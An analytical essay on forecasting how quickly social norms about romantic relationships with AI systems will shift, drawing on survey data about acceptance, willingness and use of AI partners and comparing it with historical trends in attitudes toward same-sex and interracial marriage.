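# Forecasting how fast social norms about intimate relationships with AI will change

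## What a norm is and how its speed is measured

Some people have AI romances, meaning relationships with an AI system that they regard as romantic or sexual. Most people who are not in one either disapprove or say they would not want it. Judgements like this sometimes change quickly and sometimes hardly change at all. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld 2017) tracked two of them in the United States. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, while support for letting a woman have an abortion because she could not afford more children fell from 48.9% in 1972 to 43.9% in 2016. A forecast of how fast judgements of AI romance will change needs to specify which judgement, held by whom, and in what units.

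### AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot, or a persona run on a general chatbot, that someone uses for friendship, emotional support, romance or sexual conversation. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) distinguishes companions from other chatbots by their offer of social company, whether as friend, mentor, relative or lover. The best-known dedicated app is Replika, which the software company Luka launched in 2017, reportedly as a "digital monument" to co-founder Eugenia Kuyda's dead friend (*Companion AI and Ethical Design*, 2026). Replika users name the character, design its avatar, choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner, and can call it by voice. Character.AI and Chai are newer rivals. Companion apps together have tens of millions of users, according to an Irish Examiner story on the International AI Safety Report, *People more lonely and using AI chatbots as companions,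 says report*.

A lot of AI romance happens outside these apps. In *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, the journalist Tait (2026) describes a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who began using AI in 2023 for small jobs such as counting the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she and "Theodore", a persona on Anthropic's general-purpose chatbot Claude, had declared their love. She had not been looking for a companion and said "it just kind of happened."

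*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts in a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. ChatGPT was the platform in 36.7% of them, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. Popular posts in one forum are a poor sample of all users, so the exact ratio means little, but only a very large bias could put ChatGPT behind the other two.

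People also use companion apps for general tasks. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30, and found some using Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as a confidant. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that separating "AI companions" from other chatbots is not meaningful for policy. This overlap also affects measurement, because a count of companion-app users misses people like the woman in Massachusetts.

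### What a norm consists of

A social norm is a shared expectation about what people do and what others approve of, backed by praise or sanction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, on which people conform to a norm because they believe that others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that others think people ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Without those beliefs, they would no longer want to conform. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a widespread habit but not a norm in this sense, since people would do it regardless of what they thought others did.

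There are three things to distinguish: what people do, what they personally approve of, and what they think others approve of. The last two can differ a great deal. In a 1972 study cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It matters because, according to the Encyclopedia, people's beliefs about others' views often affect their behaviour more than their own views do.

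People seem likely to misjudge what others think of AI romance. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which Replika users faced negative reactions when others found out about the relationship, and often hesitated to tell anyone. If users keep quiet, and people with no objection do too, everyone will overestimate the disapproval around them. The norm can then outlast the opinions that once supported it, and collapse abruptly when people discover what others really think. Polling only personal opinions would miss both the delay and the collapse.

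Norms also depend on roles. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, describe each type of relationship by how strongly people expect it to involve care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. For instance, people expect siblings to care strongly for each other, keep little track of who owes whom, and never mate. The researchers expect people at present to resist mating-related behaviour between humans and AI, though less when the AI is designed as a romantic companion than when it acts as a supervisor. They also think an AI long-term partner may come to seem more plausible as the systems improve, and they want the same questions repeated over the years to test this. These are predictions from a research proposal, not results. Still, a survey item about "flirting with AI" may well measure a different norm from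 one about "an AI partner".

### Acceptance, willingness, use and legal recognition

Headlines about AI romance tend to confuse four things. Acceptance is the share of people who say AI romance is acceptable for others. Willingness is the share who say they would consider an AI partner themselves. Use is the share who report romantic or companion conversations with AI in a stated period. Legal recognition is binary rather than a share, because a legislature or court either grants a status such as marriage or withholds it.

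Same-sex marriage in the United States shows how differently these can change. According to Rosenfeld, 39% of adults favoured legalising it in 2008. It was then legal in two states, Connecticut and Massachusetts, where the state's highest court had ordered it in 2003, and its supporters had lost nearly three dozen state referenda in a row. In 2015 the Supreme Court extended it to every state. Acceptance rose fairly steadily over this period, while the law changed in jumps. Willingness to enter a same-sex marriage presumably changed little, since most of the people who came to accept it were heterosexual and did not want one themselves.

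With AI romance, the gap could easily open in another direction. People can use a chatbot mostly in private and without anyone's permission, so use might rise for years while acceptance does not change. Some members of the Reddit forum already wear wedding rings for their AI partners, although no state allows such marriages.

### Two routes by which opinion changes

A population's average opinion can shift because its members change or because its membership does. Within-person change is change in public opinion that comes from individuals changing their minds. Cohort replacement is change that comes from older generations dying and younger ones reaching adulthood. (A cohort is a group of people born at about the same time.)

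Replacement is slow because few adults are replaced each year. If adult life lasts sixty years, about one adult in sixty leaves the population each year and a newcomer takes their place. Even with a huge generation gap, where 60% of newcomers accept something and 10% of leavers did, the national figure rises by only 50/60, or roughly 0.8 percentage points a year. With a gap of 30 points, it rises by half a point a year.

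Real figures are of this size. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, took the share of Americans who told the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, that sex between two adults of the same sex is "not wrong at all". It rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. They fitted a regression with two predictors, the year of the survey and the respondent's year of birth, and split the change like this:

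- change within cohorts = (coefficient on survey year) × (number of years in the period)
- cohort replacement = (coefficient on birth year) × (rise in the average birth year of adults over the period)

Between 2002 and 2018, cohort replacement contributed 8.2 points, about half a point a year, and change within cohorts contributed 21.0. Between 1973 and 1991, replacement contributed 4.8 points, but change within cohorts subtracted 4.6, so the trend stayed nearly flat. Younger, more accepting people were entering the population while people already in it became less accepting.

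Replacement therefore sets a minimum speed of change, provided that young people are more accepting than older people and nothing makes people of all ages less accepting. It continues even if no adult reconsiders. Change much faster than about half a point a year has to come mostly from people changing their minds.

Because each survey questions a new sample, the regression measures change within cohorts, which is only a proxy for change within persons. Panel studies do better because they question the same people repeatedly. In *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, Lee and Mutz (2018) argued that opinion had moved too fast for generational replacement to be the only explanation, and used a nationally representative panel from 2008 to 2016 to look for other causes.

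Same-sex marriage may be a misleading guide to how norms usually change. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, contrast a "settled dispositions" model, in which people form their views when young and keep them, with an "active updating" model, in which adults keep revising their views. They consider the first the better default and gay rights a partial exception. Across 56 survey questions in eight countries, cohort replacement, in which younger generations succeed older ones, accounted for slightly more of the change in opinion on hard-to-discuss topics than on easy ones. AI romance is probably hard to discuss too, and if opinions about it follow the same pattern, that is a reason to lean towards expecting slow change through cohort replacement.

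They find that birth cohort alone accounts for about 0.67 of the variation in American views of homosexuality that cohort and survey year explain together. This is compatible with the split above, in which Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute 79% of the 2002–2018 change to shifts within cohorts. The 0.67 includes the standing gap between old and young, which would exist even if the national average never moved. The 79% is a share of the change in that average, so it is the more relevant figure for forecasting speed.

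### Young people or a new generation?

All of this assumes that young people will keep their views, which they may not. Pew Research Center, the American polling organisation, separates three effects. An age effect comes from a person's stage of life and fades as they grow older. For example, young adults vote less than their elders, and so did the Baby Boomers before they became some of the country's most reliable voters. A cohort effect, or generation effect, stays with people who grew up at a certain time. A period effect affects everyone at once.

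A forecast depends on whether differences between age groups come from age or generation. Suppose 20-year-olds accept AI romance more than 60-year-olds do. If the gap reflects their generation, national acceptance will rise for decades as younger generations replace older ones. If it reflects their age, because more young people are single and try new things, then today's 20-year-olds will become less accepting as they get older, new 20-year-olds will take their place, and the average will stay the same.

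A single survey cannot separate the effects of age, period and generation, because anyone's age and the current year together fix their year of birth. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* uses nearly sixty years of census data to examine why young adults now marry less and move house less than young adults used to. Its model estimates that 38% of people aged 23 to 38 would be married if all of them were Millennials, and 68% if all of them belonged to the Silent Generation (born before 1946), which is a real generational difference. For moving house, the same method showed no clear difference between generations, so other factors explain the drop better.

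Such an analysis ideally needs at least fifty years of data, and ChatGPT came out in 2022, so nobody can yet know which kind of gap AI romance has.

A generation that accepts a change earlier than others can later turn against it. Among Baby Boomers, support for legal marijuana fell from 47% in 1978 to 17% in 1990, during a political campaign against drugs, and then recovered to 50% by 2015. Ageing cannot explain the fall, because the public mood had turned and young people shared it. Only 21% of Generation X, whose oldest members were then in their early to mid-twenties, supported legalization in 1990.

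### Points per year and log-odds

The obvious measure of speed is percentage points per year. Rosenfeld computed it for 483 attitude questions in the General Social Survey, each asked at least three times over ten years or more. The median question moved 0.24 points a year, and 95% moved less than 0.97. Opinion on same-sex marriage moved 1.76. Most opinions barely move, so the fastest case on record may be a poor model for AI romance.

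Points mislead when trends start from different levels. The alternative is the log-odds rate, the yearly change in ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the share who accept. The fraction p/(1−p) is the odds, the number who accept for each one who does not, and ln is the natural logarithm. Take two invented countries, each followed for ten years:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 10% to 20% | 45% to 55% |
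| Points per year | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Odds at the start | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Odds at the end | 0.25 | 1.22 |
| Odds multiplied by | 2.25 | 1.49 |
| Log-odds rate per year | 0.081 | 0.040 |

A and B moved equally fast in percentage points, but A moved twice as fast in log-odds. Log-odds might be the fairer measure if each person has a leaning for or against, most leanings are close to the average, and people answer "acceptable" once their leaning passes some threshold. In B the threshold is near the average, so a small shift in leanings carries many people across it. In A the threshold is far from the average, where there are few people, so it takes about twice the shift to convert the same number.

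The choice of measure changes the forecast. Given the same first ten years of data, A reaches 40% after thirty years if it keeps gaining one point a year, but 56% if its log-odds keep rising at the same rate. Constant log-odds growth produces an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first and fastest around the midpoint.

Log-odds can exaggerate changes near the ends of the scale. Rosenfeld gives the example of a rise from 0.1% to 1%, which probably reflects little or no real change in public opinion but in log-odds is nearly three times as large as A's change over the whole decade. The measured speed also depends on how neutral answers are coded. Rosenfeld counted people who neither agreed nor disagreed with same-sex marriage as not approving. If he had dropped neutral answers from every question, approval of several kinds of interracial marriage would have changed more than approval of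 same-sex marriage, because "neither favor nor oppose" was generally the most common reply to the interracial marriage questions. Many people may also give neutral answers about AI romance because the subject is so new.

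## What surveys say about AI romance in 2025 and 2026

Pollsters broadly agree that between 5% and 10% of Americans say they would consider an AI partner and that most of the rest firmly rule it out. Their estimates of how many people already have some romantic or companionable relationship with an AI range from under 1% to 28%, mostly because they count different things. Very few pollsters have asked whether people accept AI romance in others, which is the most important measure for forecasting norms.

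### Acceptance

The most direct measure comes from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that surveys people around the world about AI every two months in its Global Dialogues series. In CIP's *How the World Lives with AI*, 17% of respondents consider AI romantic partners acceptable and 11% would personally consider a romantic relationship with an AI. An earlier CIP post, *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, describes the same results as "nearly 1 in 5" and "more than 1 in 10", so the two posts do not show a fall in acceptance or interest.

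CIP ran these surveys itself, questioning more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over 2025. The findings on relationships come from three rounds, with 986 people in March, 1,058 in May and 1,032 in August. A thousand people across 70 countries is about fifteen per country, too few to draw conclusions about any single country. To measure acceptance, CIP asked whether it is acceptable "to form a romantic relationship with an AI". The willingness item was conditional. Agnew, CIP's research director, writes that people would consider such a relationship "should AI become advanced enough", so some of the 11% may have no interest in any chatbot that exists now.

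CIP's sample seems to overrepresent keen AI users, although CIP describes it as globally representative. In the sample, 67% use AI for emotional support at least monthly, whereas about 10% of American adults ever use a chatbot for emotional support or advice (discussed below). Differences between countries probably don't explain all of that gap. Keen users are probably more accepting than other people, so 17% is more likely to be too high than too low for the world's adults.

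CIP also found that 54% accept AI companions for lonely people, three times the share who accept AI romantic partners. People seem much more accepting of AI when it is used to relieve loneliness than when it is used for romance, even if the software is the same. They can accept this use without believing it helps. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help (*Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

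No American pollster seems to have asked a national sample CIP's acceptance question. The closest poll is by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on technology policy. It surveyed over 2,000 registered voters in mid-February, apparently in 2025. MacKenzie's *Voters Alarmed by AI Chatbots’ Impacts, Polling Finds* reports that 61% called it unacceptable for a company to provide chatbots "designed to form romantic or erotic relationships", and 82% agreed that the law should keep under-16s away from them.

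That is a judgement of companies, and people may judge users less harshly. Many people who dislike casinos do not look down on a neighbour who gambles. The phrase "designed to form" also hints at manipulation, and the same poll covered AI's effect on young people, which may have made respondents more protective. However, the 39% who did not answer "unacceptable" presumably include many who were unsure. If CIP's 17% is a rough lower guide and this 39% is a ceiling, American acceptance of AI romance is plausibly between 15% and 35%. That is a wide range for the starting point of a forecast, and no existing poll narrows it much.

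### An experiment on relational norms

Polls of acceptance reveal little about what people object to. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, an Oxford-led study by Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, looked at this more closely by surveying 432 US adults, a sample representative by gender. Participants were asked to imagine a world ten years from now that includes AI agents, and to consider seven relationships: co-workers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, mental health provider and patient, customer and seller, close friends, and long-term romantic partners. Each pair was either two humans or a human and a superintelligent AI, depending on the condition. Participants rated how far each party should, or should not, follow four norms: care, hierarchy, transaction and mating.

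The human and AI versions differed most for romantic partnership. Participants strongly endorsed care and mating between human partners and often resisted both when one partner was an AI.

Participants also judged some behaviour similarly whether or not an AI was involved. The team compared the two sets of ratings with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if two groups answer identically and 1 if their answers do not overlap. For transaction between romantic partners, meaning how much the two should keep track of favours and debts, it was 0.15, too small to count as a difference in a sample of this size. For romantic behaviour between a teacher and a student it was 0.08, because people think it is wrong whether or not the teacher is a machine. Participants therefore applied some of the same norms to a partnership when one partner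 was an AI. They objected to love and sex in particular, and they also wanted humans to keep at least equal authority in nearly every relationship.

Participants resisted even though the AI in the scenario was superintelligent. If people objected to AI romance only because present chatbots are poor company, imagining a far better one should have removed most of the objection. This is some evidence that better products alone will not make AI romance acceptable, but it is weak, because imagining a superintelligent partner is very different from having a sister who lives with one. The ratings also don't quite measure acceptance, since someone can think that an AI has no duty to love its user and still see nothing wrong with the user loving it.

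### Willingness

*Do you think you could ever have a romantic relationship* (2025), a YouGov poll of 5,484 US adults on 16 October 2025, has the largest sample. The question ended "with an AI chatbot companion?" YouGov is a commercial polling firm and named no outside client. One of the six answers took 81%, and it is safe to read that as the firmest no. The other five took between 1% and 8% each. At most 19% therefore said yes in some form, and the figure was about 6% if the options ran in the usual order from yes to no.

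Verasight, another commercial pollster, got a similar result seven months later in a self-funded survey of 1,000 US adults. On 11 May 2026, it asked how likely they were, "if given the opportunity", to "consider AI as a potential romantic partner". Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026) reports that 92% were unlikely to, including 88% who chose "not likely at all", and 8% were likely to. The scale had three degrees of "likely" and two of "unlikely", which if anything would push the 8% up.

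That 8% consists of 1.6% who answered "somewhat likely", 4.1% "likely" and 2.0% "very likely". The mildest answer was the least common, which is odd because people warming to an unusual idea would probably choose it most often. This may be chance, since the 8% is only about 80 people, but it could also mean that some of them clicked without reading. In that case, real willingness may be a little below 8%.

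A third survey covers only young people. The Institute for Family Studies, an American research group concerned with marriage and family life, had YouGov survey 2,000 adults under 40, probably in late 2024. The report, Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships*, divides respondents who were neither married nor cohabiting as follows:

- 7% saw potential benefits and were open to an AI romantic partner, including fewer than 1% who already had one
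- 22% had mixed feelings or were unsure
- 71% were against it or not comfortable with it

Undecided respondents matter for a forecast. Verasight's survey had no undecided option, and 92% of respondents said no. The Institute for Family Studies survey had one, and more than a fifth of respondents chose it, three times as many as were open to the idea. The samples differ in age and marital status, so the comparison is loose, but some of Verasight's 92% have presumably never thought about the question. Their opinions may be easier to change than "not likely at all" suggests.

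In the Institute's survey, people with lower incomes and less education were more open to an AI partner. Over 80% of unpartnered respondents earning $100,000 or more were opposed or uncomfortable, compared with 64% of those earning under $40,000. Only slightly more than 10% of daily users of online pornography were open to an AI partner, but that was about twice the share among people who rarely or never watched it.

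Interest looks even lower in Britain. In YouGov's *Younger consumers show more awareness of AI companions but comfort remains low*, 2% chose a romantic partnership when asked what type of AI companion they would want. Respondents picked one favourite from several types, so the 2% excludes people who would consider a romance but would prefer a virtual pet.

### Use

Estimates differ greatly, and two careful surveys from the first half of 2026 illustrate why. Between 17 and 23 February, Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults from a panel of randomly selected adults. It asked those who use chatbots, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?", followed by a list of purposes. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4% of all adults use them "for companionship" and 10% "for emotional support or advice".

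Elon University in North Carolina, by contrast, classes 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". YouGov did the fieldwork between 18 and 22 May, three months after Pew's, and interviewed 4,268 people to find 1,000 who qualified. Washington Post staff helped write the questions. Nothing that happened between the two surveys could explain a rise from 4% to 27%.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the main report on the survey, defines companion users as people who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes: entertaining themselves, sharing thoughts and experiences, getting advice on personal matters, seeking companionship when lonely, discussing feelings, role-playing scenarios, and chatting romantically. Asking ChatGPT for a limerick for fun was therefore enough to qualify. When asked to describe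 their relationship with AI, 45% of these users said it was just a tool, like a search engine or calculator.

The detailed results, in Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, give the share of companion users who chose each purpose. Multiplying each share by 27% turns it into a share of all internet-using adults, which can then stand beside the closest item from Pew:

| Purpose | Elon: share of companion users | Elon: share of internet-using adults | Pew: closest item, share of all adults |
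|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% | 25% (fun or entertainment) |
| Personal advice | 38% | 10% | 10% (emotional support or advice) |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% | 10% (the same item) |
| Companionship when lonely | 20% | 5% | 4% (companionship) |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2.4% | no such item |

The two surveys mostly agree when we compare people who use chatbots for the same purposes. Pew could have reported a headline figure close to Elon's by counting everyone who uses a chatbot for fun as a companion user. The 2.4% is the only figure in either survey that specifically measures AI romance.

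Shimabukuro (2026), in a review written with help from Claude, makes the same complaint about the entertainment item but adds that self-reports may also undercount companionship. Stanford researchers surveyed Character.AI users, some of whom also donated their conversations. Fewer than 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but in over 80% of the donated conversations, the user was looking for emotional or social support. People who donate their chats may be unusual, and the 12% figure excludes users for whom companionship was a secondary reason. Still, people do start confiding in a chatbot without thinking of it as companionship, and some who do think of it that way would rather not tell a pollster.

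### Why other estimates run so much higher

Several other numbers circulate widely, and most are larger:

- In November 2025 Verasight asked 1,000 US adults, "Have you ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with an AI chatbot?" In Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* (2025), 6% said yes.
- Talker Research, a commercial survey company, polled 2,000 Americans online in the first week of July 2026. Talker Research's *1 in 10 Americans have had a flirty conversation with AI* (2026) puts the share who have had a flirty or romantic conversation with a chatbot at 11%.
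- The dating company Match funds an annual survey, Singles in America, with researchers from the Kinsey Institute. The 2025 edition, according to Match (2025), covered 5,001 single adults, with data collection by the panel company Dynata. Alice 96.5's *Does an A.I. Boyfriend or Girlfriend Count as Cheating*, a radio station's account of the results, says 16% had interacted with AI as a romantic companion.
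- A Texas counselling practice surveyed adults for Vantage Point's *Artificial Romance* and found that 28% claimed at least one "intimate or romantic relationship" with an AI.
- The marketing agency VML found that 49% of its Gen Z respondents (the generation born from about 1997) reported a meaningful relationship with AI, as Axios' *Singles want AI help, not AI partners* (2026) mentions.

Differences in wording explain a good part of the spread. Match's question gave the example of "companionship or emotional support" like that from a romantic partner, so a single person who had talked to ChatGPT about a bad week could honestly say yes. "Intimate or romantic" in the Vantage Point survey has the same problem, since a conversation about one's health is intimate, and "meaningful relationship" could mean almost anything.

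The surveys also differ in population and time span. Match surveyed only single people, VML's figure covers only young people, and Elon left out people who do not use the internet. Talker's figure and Verasight's 6% cover all of a respondent's past chatbot use, while Elon's covers six months.

Most of these surveys rely on opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. These people spend a lot of time online, and some click through as fast as they can. Careless answers distort the results especially when the true figure is small. Suppose that 3% of people have had a romantic chat with an AI, and that 6% of a panel answer yes or no at random. The survey result will then be 0.94 × 3% + 0.06 × 50%, or about 5.8%, nearly double the true figure. The same random answers would not change a true figure of 50%.

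A survey with opt-in recruitment can still be useful. YouGov's panel is opt-in, but after matching and weighting, Elon's results from it were close to Pew's. Pew's method has its own weakness, since refusals and dropouts at every stage leave a cumulative response rate of 3%. But Pew recruits at random and publishes its question wording, so its errors are easier to judge than those of a counselling practice or a marketing agency, both of which also benefit from striking results.

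The Tom's Guide article *Study* wrongly credits the 28% figure to the Institute for Family Studies, which found that fewer than 1% of unpartnered young adults had an AI partner.

The most defensible estimate is that 2% to 3% of American adults have romantic chats with AI in any six-month period, and that perhaps twice as many have ever felt attached to a chatbot. Talker's 11% is hard to reconcile with this. About half of American adults use chatbots, so 11% would mean that more than a fifth of users have flirted with one, which is possible if a single joking exchange counts.

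### Cheating and refusing to date

People enforce norms with sanctions, and pollsters have asked about two sanctions against AI romance: calling it cheating and turning down a date because of it.

The Kinsey Institute and DatingAdvice.com surveyed 2,000 single American adults about cheating in April and May 2025, using a sample that matched census figures on sex, age, race and region (Mendelson, 2025). Nearly a third said sexting with an AI is infidelity and 29% said the same of forming a romantic connection with one, while 72% objected to sexting another human, according to Vice's *People Are Cheating on Their Partners With AI*. The figure for sexting a human is more than twice as high as the figure for sexting an AI, so Vice's description of bots as "just a step behind actual people" understates the gap. Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots* cites a figure of 61% from the same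 survey. That looks like the sum of the two AI answers, which would double-count anyone who gave both.

In Match's survey of singles, 40% said having an AI boyfriend or girlfriend counts as cheating. Talker Research found that 24% of all adults consider flirting with AI cheating. The results are compatible, since an ongoing relationship is more serious than a flirtation.

However, whether people consider AI romance cheating is a poor guide to whether they accept it. Almost everyone accepts romance between humans, and because they take it seriously, 72% object when a partner sexts someone else. A person who thinks an AI girlfriend is a silly toy may not see her as a rival. If AI relationships become more normal, the share of people who call them cheating could therefore rise, and a forecaster would be wrong to read that rise as growing disapproval.

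Refusing to date someone is a clearer sanction, because it penalises people who are free to do as they like. Match Group, which owns Tinder, Hinge and Match.com, surveyed about 1,000 US singles aged 18 to 39. Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026) reports that two in five would refuse to date someone who uses an AI companion app, rising to 51% among women aged 18 to 24. It also reports that 47% viewed AI negatively in romantic relationships.

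Match Group runs dating apps, so it has a motive to publicise this finding. The survey question also covered companion apps in general, which many people use without romance, and nobody knows how many respondents would act on their answer if they liked the person. Even so, if 40% of potential partners would reject someone for using a companion app, single people who use one have a strong reason not to mention it.

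### Age and country

The effect of cohort replacement on attitudes toward AI romance depends on how young and old people's views differ, and for chatbots the direction of that difference is inconsistent.

Young adults use AI for companionship, emotional support and flirting more than older adults do. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 7% of adults under 30 use chatbots for companionship, compared with 1% of those aged 65 and over. For emotional support, the figures are 20% and 2%. Talker found that 27% of Gen Z had had a flirty chat with an AI, compared with 2% of baby boomers.

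But young people also judge AI romance more harshly on several measures. In the same Talker survey, 36% of Gen Z called flirting with AI cheating, compared with 24% of all adults. The Institute for Family Studies found that 74% of unpartnered Gen Z adults were opposed to or uncomfortable with an AI partner, compared with 67% of unpartnered Millennials. And 49% of adults under 30 told Pew that chatbots do more to hurt lonely people than to help them, ten points more than adults overall.

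Pew's figure is less negative than it looks, because young adults were also more likely than older people to say that chatbots help (23% to 19%). In both groups, about twice as many people answered "hurt" as "help". The main difference is that older people were more often unsure. Young adults seem to have stronger opinions about AI companionship in both directions, as one would expect from people who know somebody who uses it. It is therefore not established that acceptance of AI romance will rise as younger generations replace older ones.

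The main evidence for a generational shift is an international survey from June 2026. YouGov questioned 9,912 people in the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, Indonesia and Hong Kong for Star X Gen, a media company in Tokyo. *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance*, an Agence France-Presse story published by GMA Network, reports that 48% of people aged 18 to 24 and 47% of those aged 25 to 34 thought "AI intimacy companions" would improve human happiness through emotional support in the next decade. Only a quarter of people aged 55 and over agreed. When the question was about deeper connection and sexual wellbeing, the share who agreed fell to 32% in the youngest group and 38% among those aged 25 to 34.

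YouGov asked about benefits to humanity, not acceptance, and its category ranged from chatbots to sex dolls. A person can expect AI companions to comfort many people and still think less of a colleague who dates one, or expect no benefit but think such relationships are nobody else's business.

Countries differed even more than age groups. The shares who thought AI companions would improve connection and sexual wellness were:

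| Place | Share of all adults |
|---|---|
| Indonesia | 50% |
| Hong Kong | 34% |
| Japan | 24% |
| United States | 20% |
| Germany | 15% |
| Britain | 9% |

YouGov's figures show a weaker divide than the "profound ideological split between Western and Asian markets" it described. Japan is closer to the United States than to Hong Kong, and the United States is closer to Japan than to Britain. Indonesia is the outlier, but an online panel there probably leans more towards young city dwellers than a British one does. A single forecast for "the West" or "Asia" would hide most of the variation.

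Of all respondents, 17% would consider using an "AI intimacy doll" and 59% would not. In Japan and Germany, younger adults were nearly twice as likely to consider one as the national average. In Japan, more than a third of younger adults believed such dolls could provide a sense of love, outnumbering those who disagreed.

### The only question asked twice

Each of these results is a single reading, so none shows how fast attitudes are changing. Nobody seems to have published a survey that asked comparable samples the same question about romance with chatbots twice. The Institute for Family Studies' 7%, YouGov's figure of about 6% and Verasight's 8% don't show that willingness stayed flat from late 2024 to May 2026, because the first covers unpartnered people under 40, the other two cover all adults, and each survey asked a different question. Willingness could have risen or fallen by half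 without showing up in that comparison.

The closest thing to a trend concerns sex robots. YouGov asked 1,146 US adults in September 2017 and 1,206 in February 2020 the same questions, and published both sets of tables in *Robot Sex* (2020). One question was whether using "a robot designed for sex" is morally acceptable. The first two rows below give the answers for a robot that resembles a human.

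| | September 2017 | February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 26% | 32% |
| Morally unacceptable | 43% | 34% |
| Would consider sex with a robot | 16% | 22% |
| Would not consider it | 65% | 51% |
| Would call it cheating by a partner | 32% | 27% |
| Would not call it cheating | 33% | 31% |

Acceptance rose by 6 points in 29 months, or 2.5 points a year (0.12 a year in log-odds). In percentage points, that is faster than support for same-sex marriage, which rose 1.76 a year in Rosenfeld's data. But the samples for this question were about a thousand people each, so sampling error alone makes any rise from 2 to 10 points plausible, or 0.8 to 4 points a year. The low end would be fast but not unusual, while the high end would be more than twice the rate for same-sex marriage.

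The rise came almost entirely from people under 55. Acceptance went from 32% to 42% among those aged 18 to 34 and from 27% to 37% among those 35 to 54, but only from 21% to 22% among older people. YouGov (2020) also reports a 12-point rise in willingness among the youngest group. Cohort replacement cannot produce changes this large in under three years, so either people changed their minds or YouGov's panel attracted a different sort of person in 2020.

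The fall in the share who would call it cheating probably reflects more people declining to answer (17% in 2020, up from 11% in 2017) rather than a change in opinion. The share who said it would not be cheating also fell slightly. Among those who answered, 36% called it cheating in 2017 and 33% in 2020, a difference within sampling error.

Respondents' own acceptance appeared to rise, but their expectations of others' acceptance did not. The share who thought robot sex would become a commonly accepted practice within fifty years was 49% in 2017 and 48% in 2020.

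In a 2013 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans, 9% said they would have sex with a robot and 42% said doing so would be cheating, according to Gizmodo's *Nearly 1 in 10 Americans Would Have Sex With a Robot*. These results are consistent with the trend in the later polls, but they come from a separate poll and do not extend the series. In both 2013 and 2020, sex robots were also close to imaginary for nearly everyone who answered. Opinions about a hypothetical product can change quickly because nobody has anything at stake in them, whereas half of adults already use chatbots. The robot figures provide the only measured rate of change on a related subject, but they are too imprecise, and too far from chatbots, to use as the rate for AI romance.

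## Interracial and same-sex marriage

The sex-robot polls span only 29 months, but there are decades of data on marriage norms. Gallup has asked Americans about marriage between Black and white people since 1958 and about same-sex marriage since 1996. Most opposed both at the start, and most accept both now. The two series are good evidence of how long a successful change takes and whose opinions shift, but they are little help in judging how often such changes succeed, since people choose them as examples because they succeeded.

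### Interracial marriage

The share of Americans who approve of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) ranks this among the largest shifts in opinion the company has recorded.

| Year | Approve |
|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% |
| 1968 | 20% |
| 1997 | 64% |
| 2007 | 77% |
| 2011 | 86% |
| 2021 | 94% |

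According to Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages*, more people disapproved of these marriages than approved until 1983, and approval first polled above half in 1997. Approval may have passed half somewhat earlier, because the previous reading was 48% and opinion on a subject like this rarely jumps 16 points from one poll to the next. Gallup has also changed the wording of the question since 1958, but neither problem casts much doubt on the overall rise of 90 points.

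In Loving v. Virginia (1967), the Supreme Court legalised interracial marriage in every state. A year later, 20% of Americans approved of it, and Gallup did not find majority approval until thirty years after the ruling. In this case, legal change was a poor indicator of public acceptance.

Approval also did not clearly rise faster after the Loving ruling. It rose by 1.6 percentage points a year between 1958 and 1968, 1.5 between 1968 and 1997, and 1.25 between 1997 and 2021. The ruling may still have mattered, since approval might have stalled without it.

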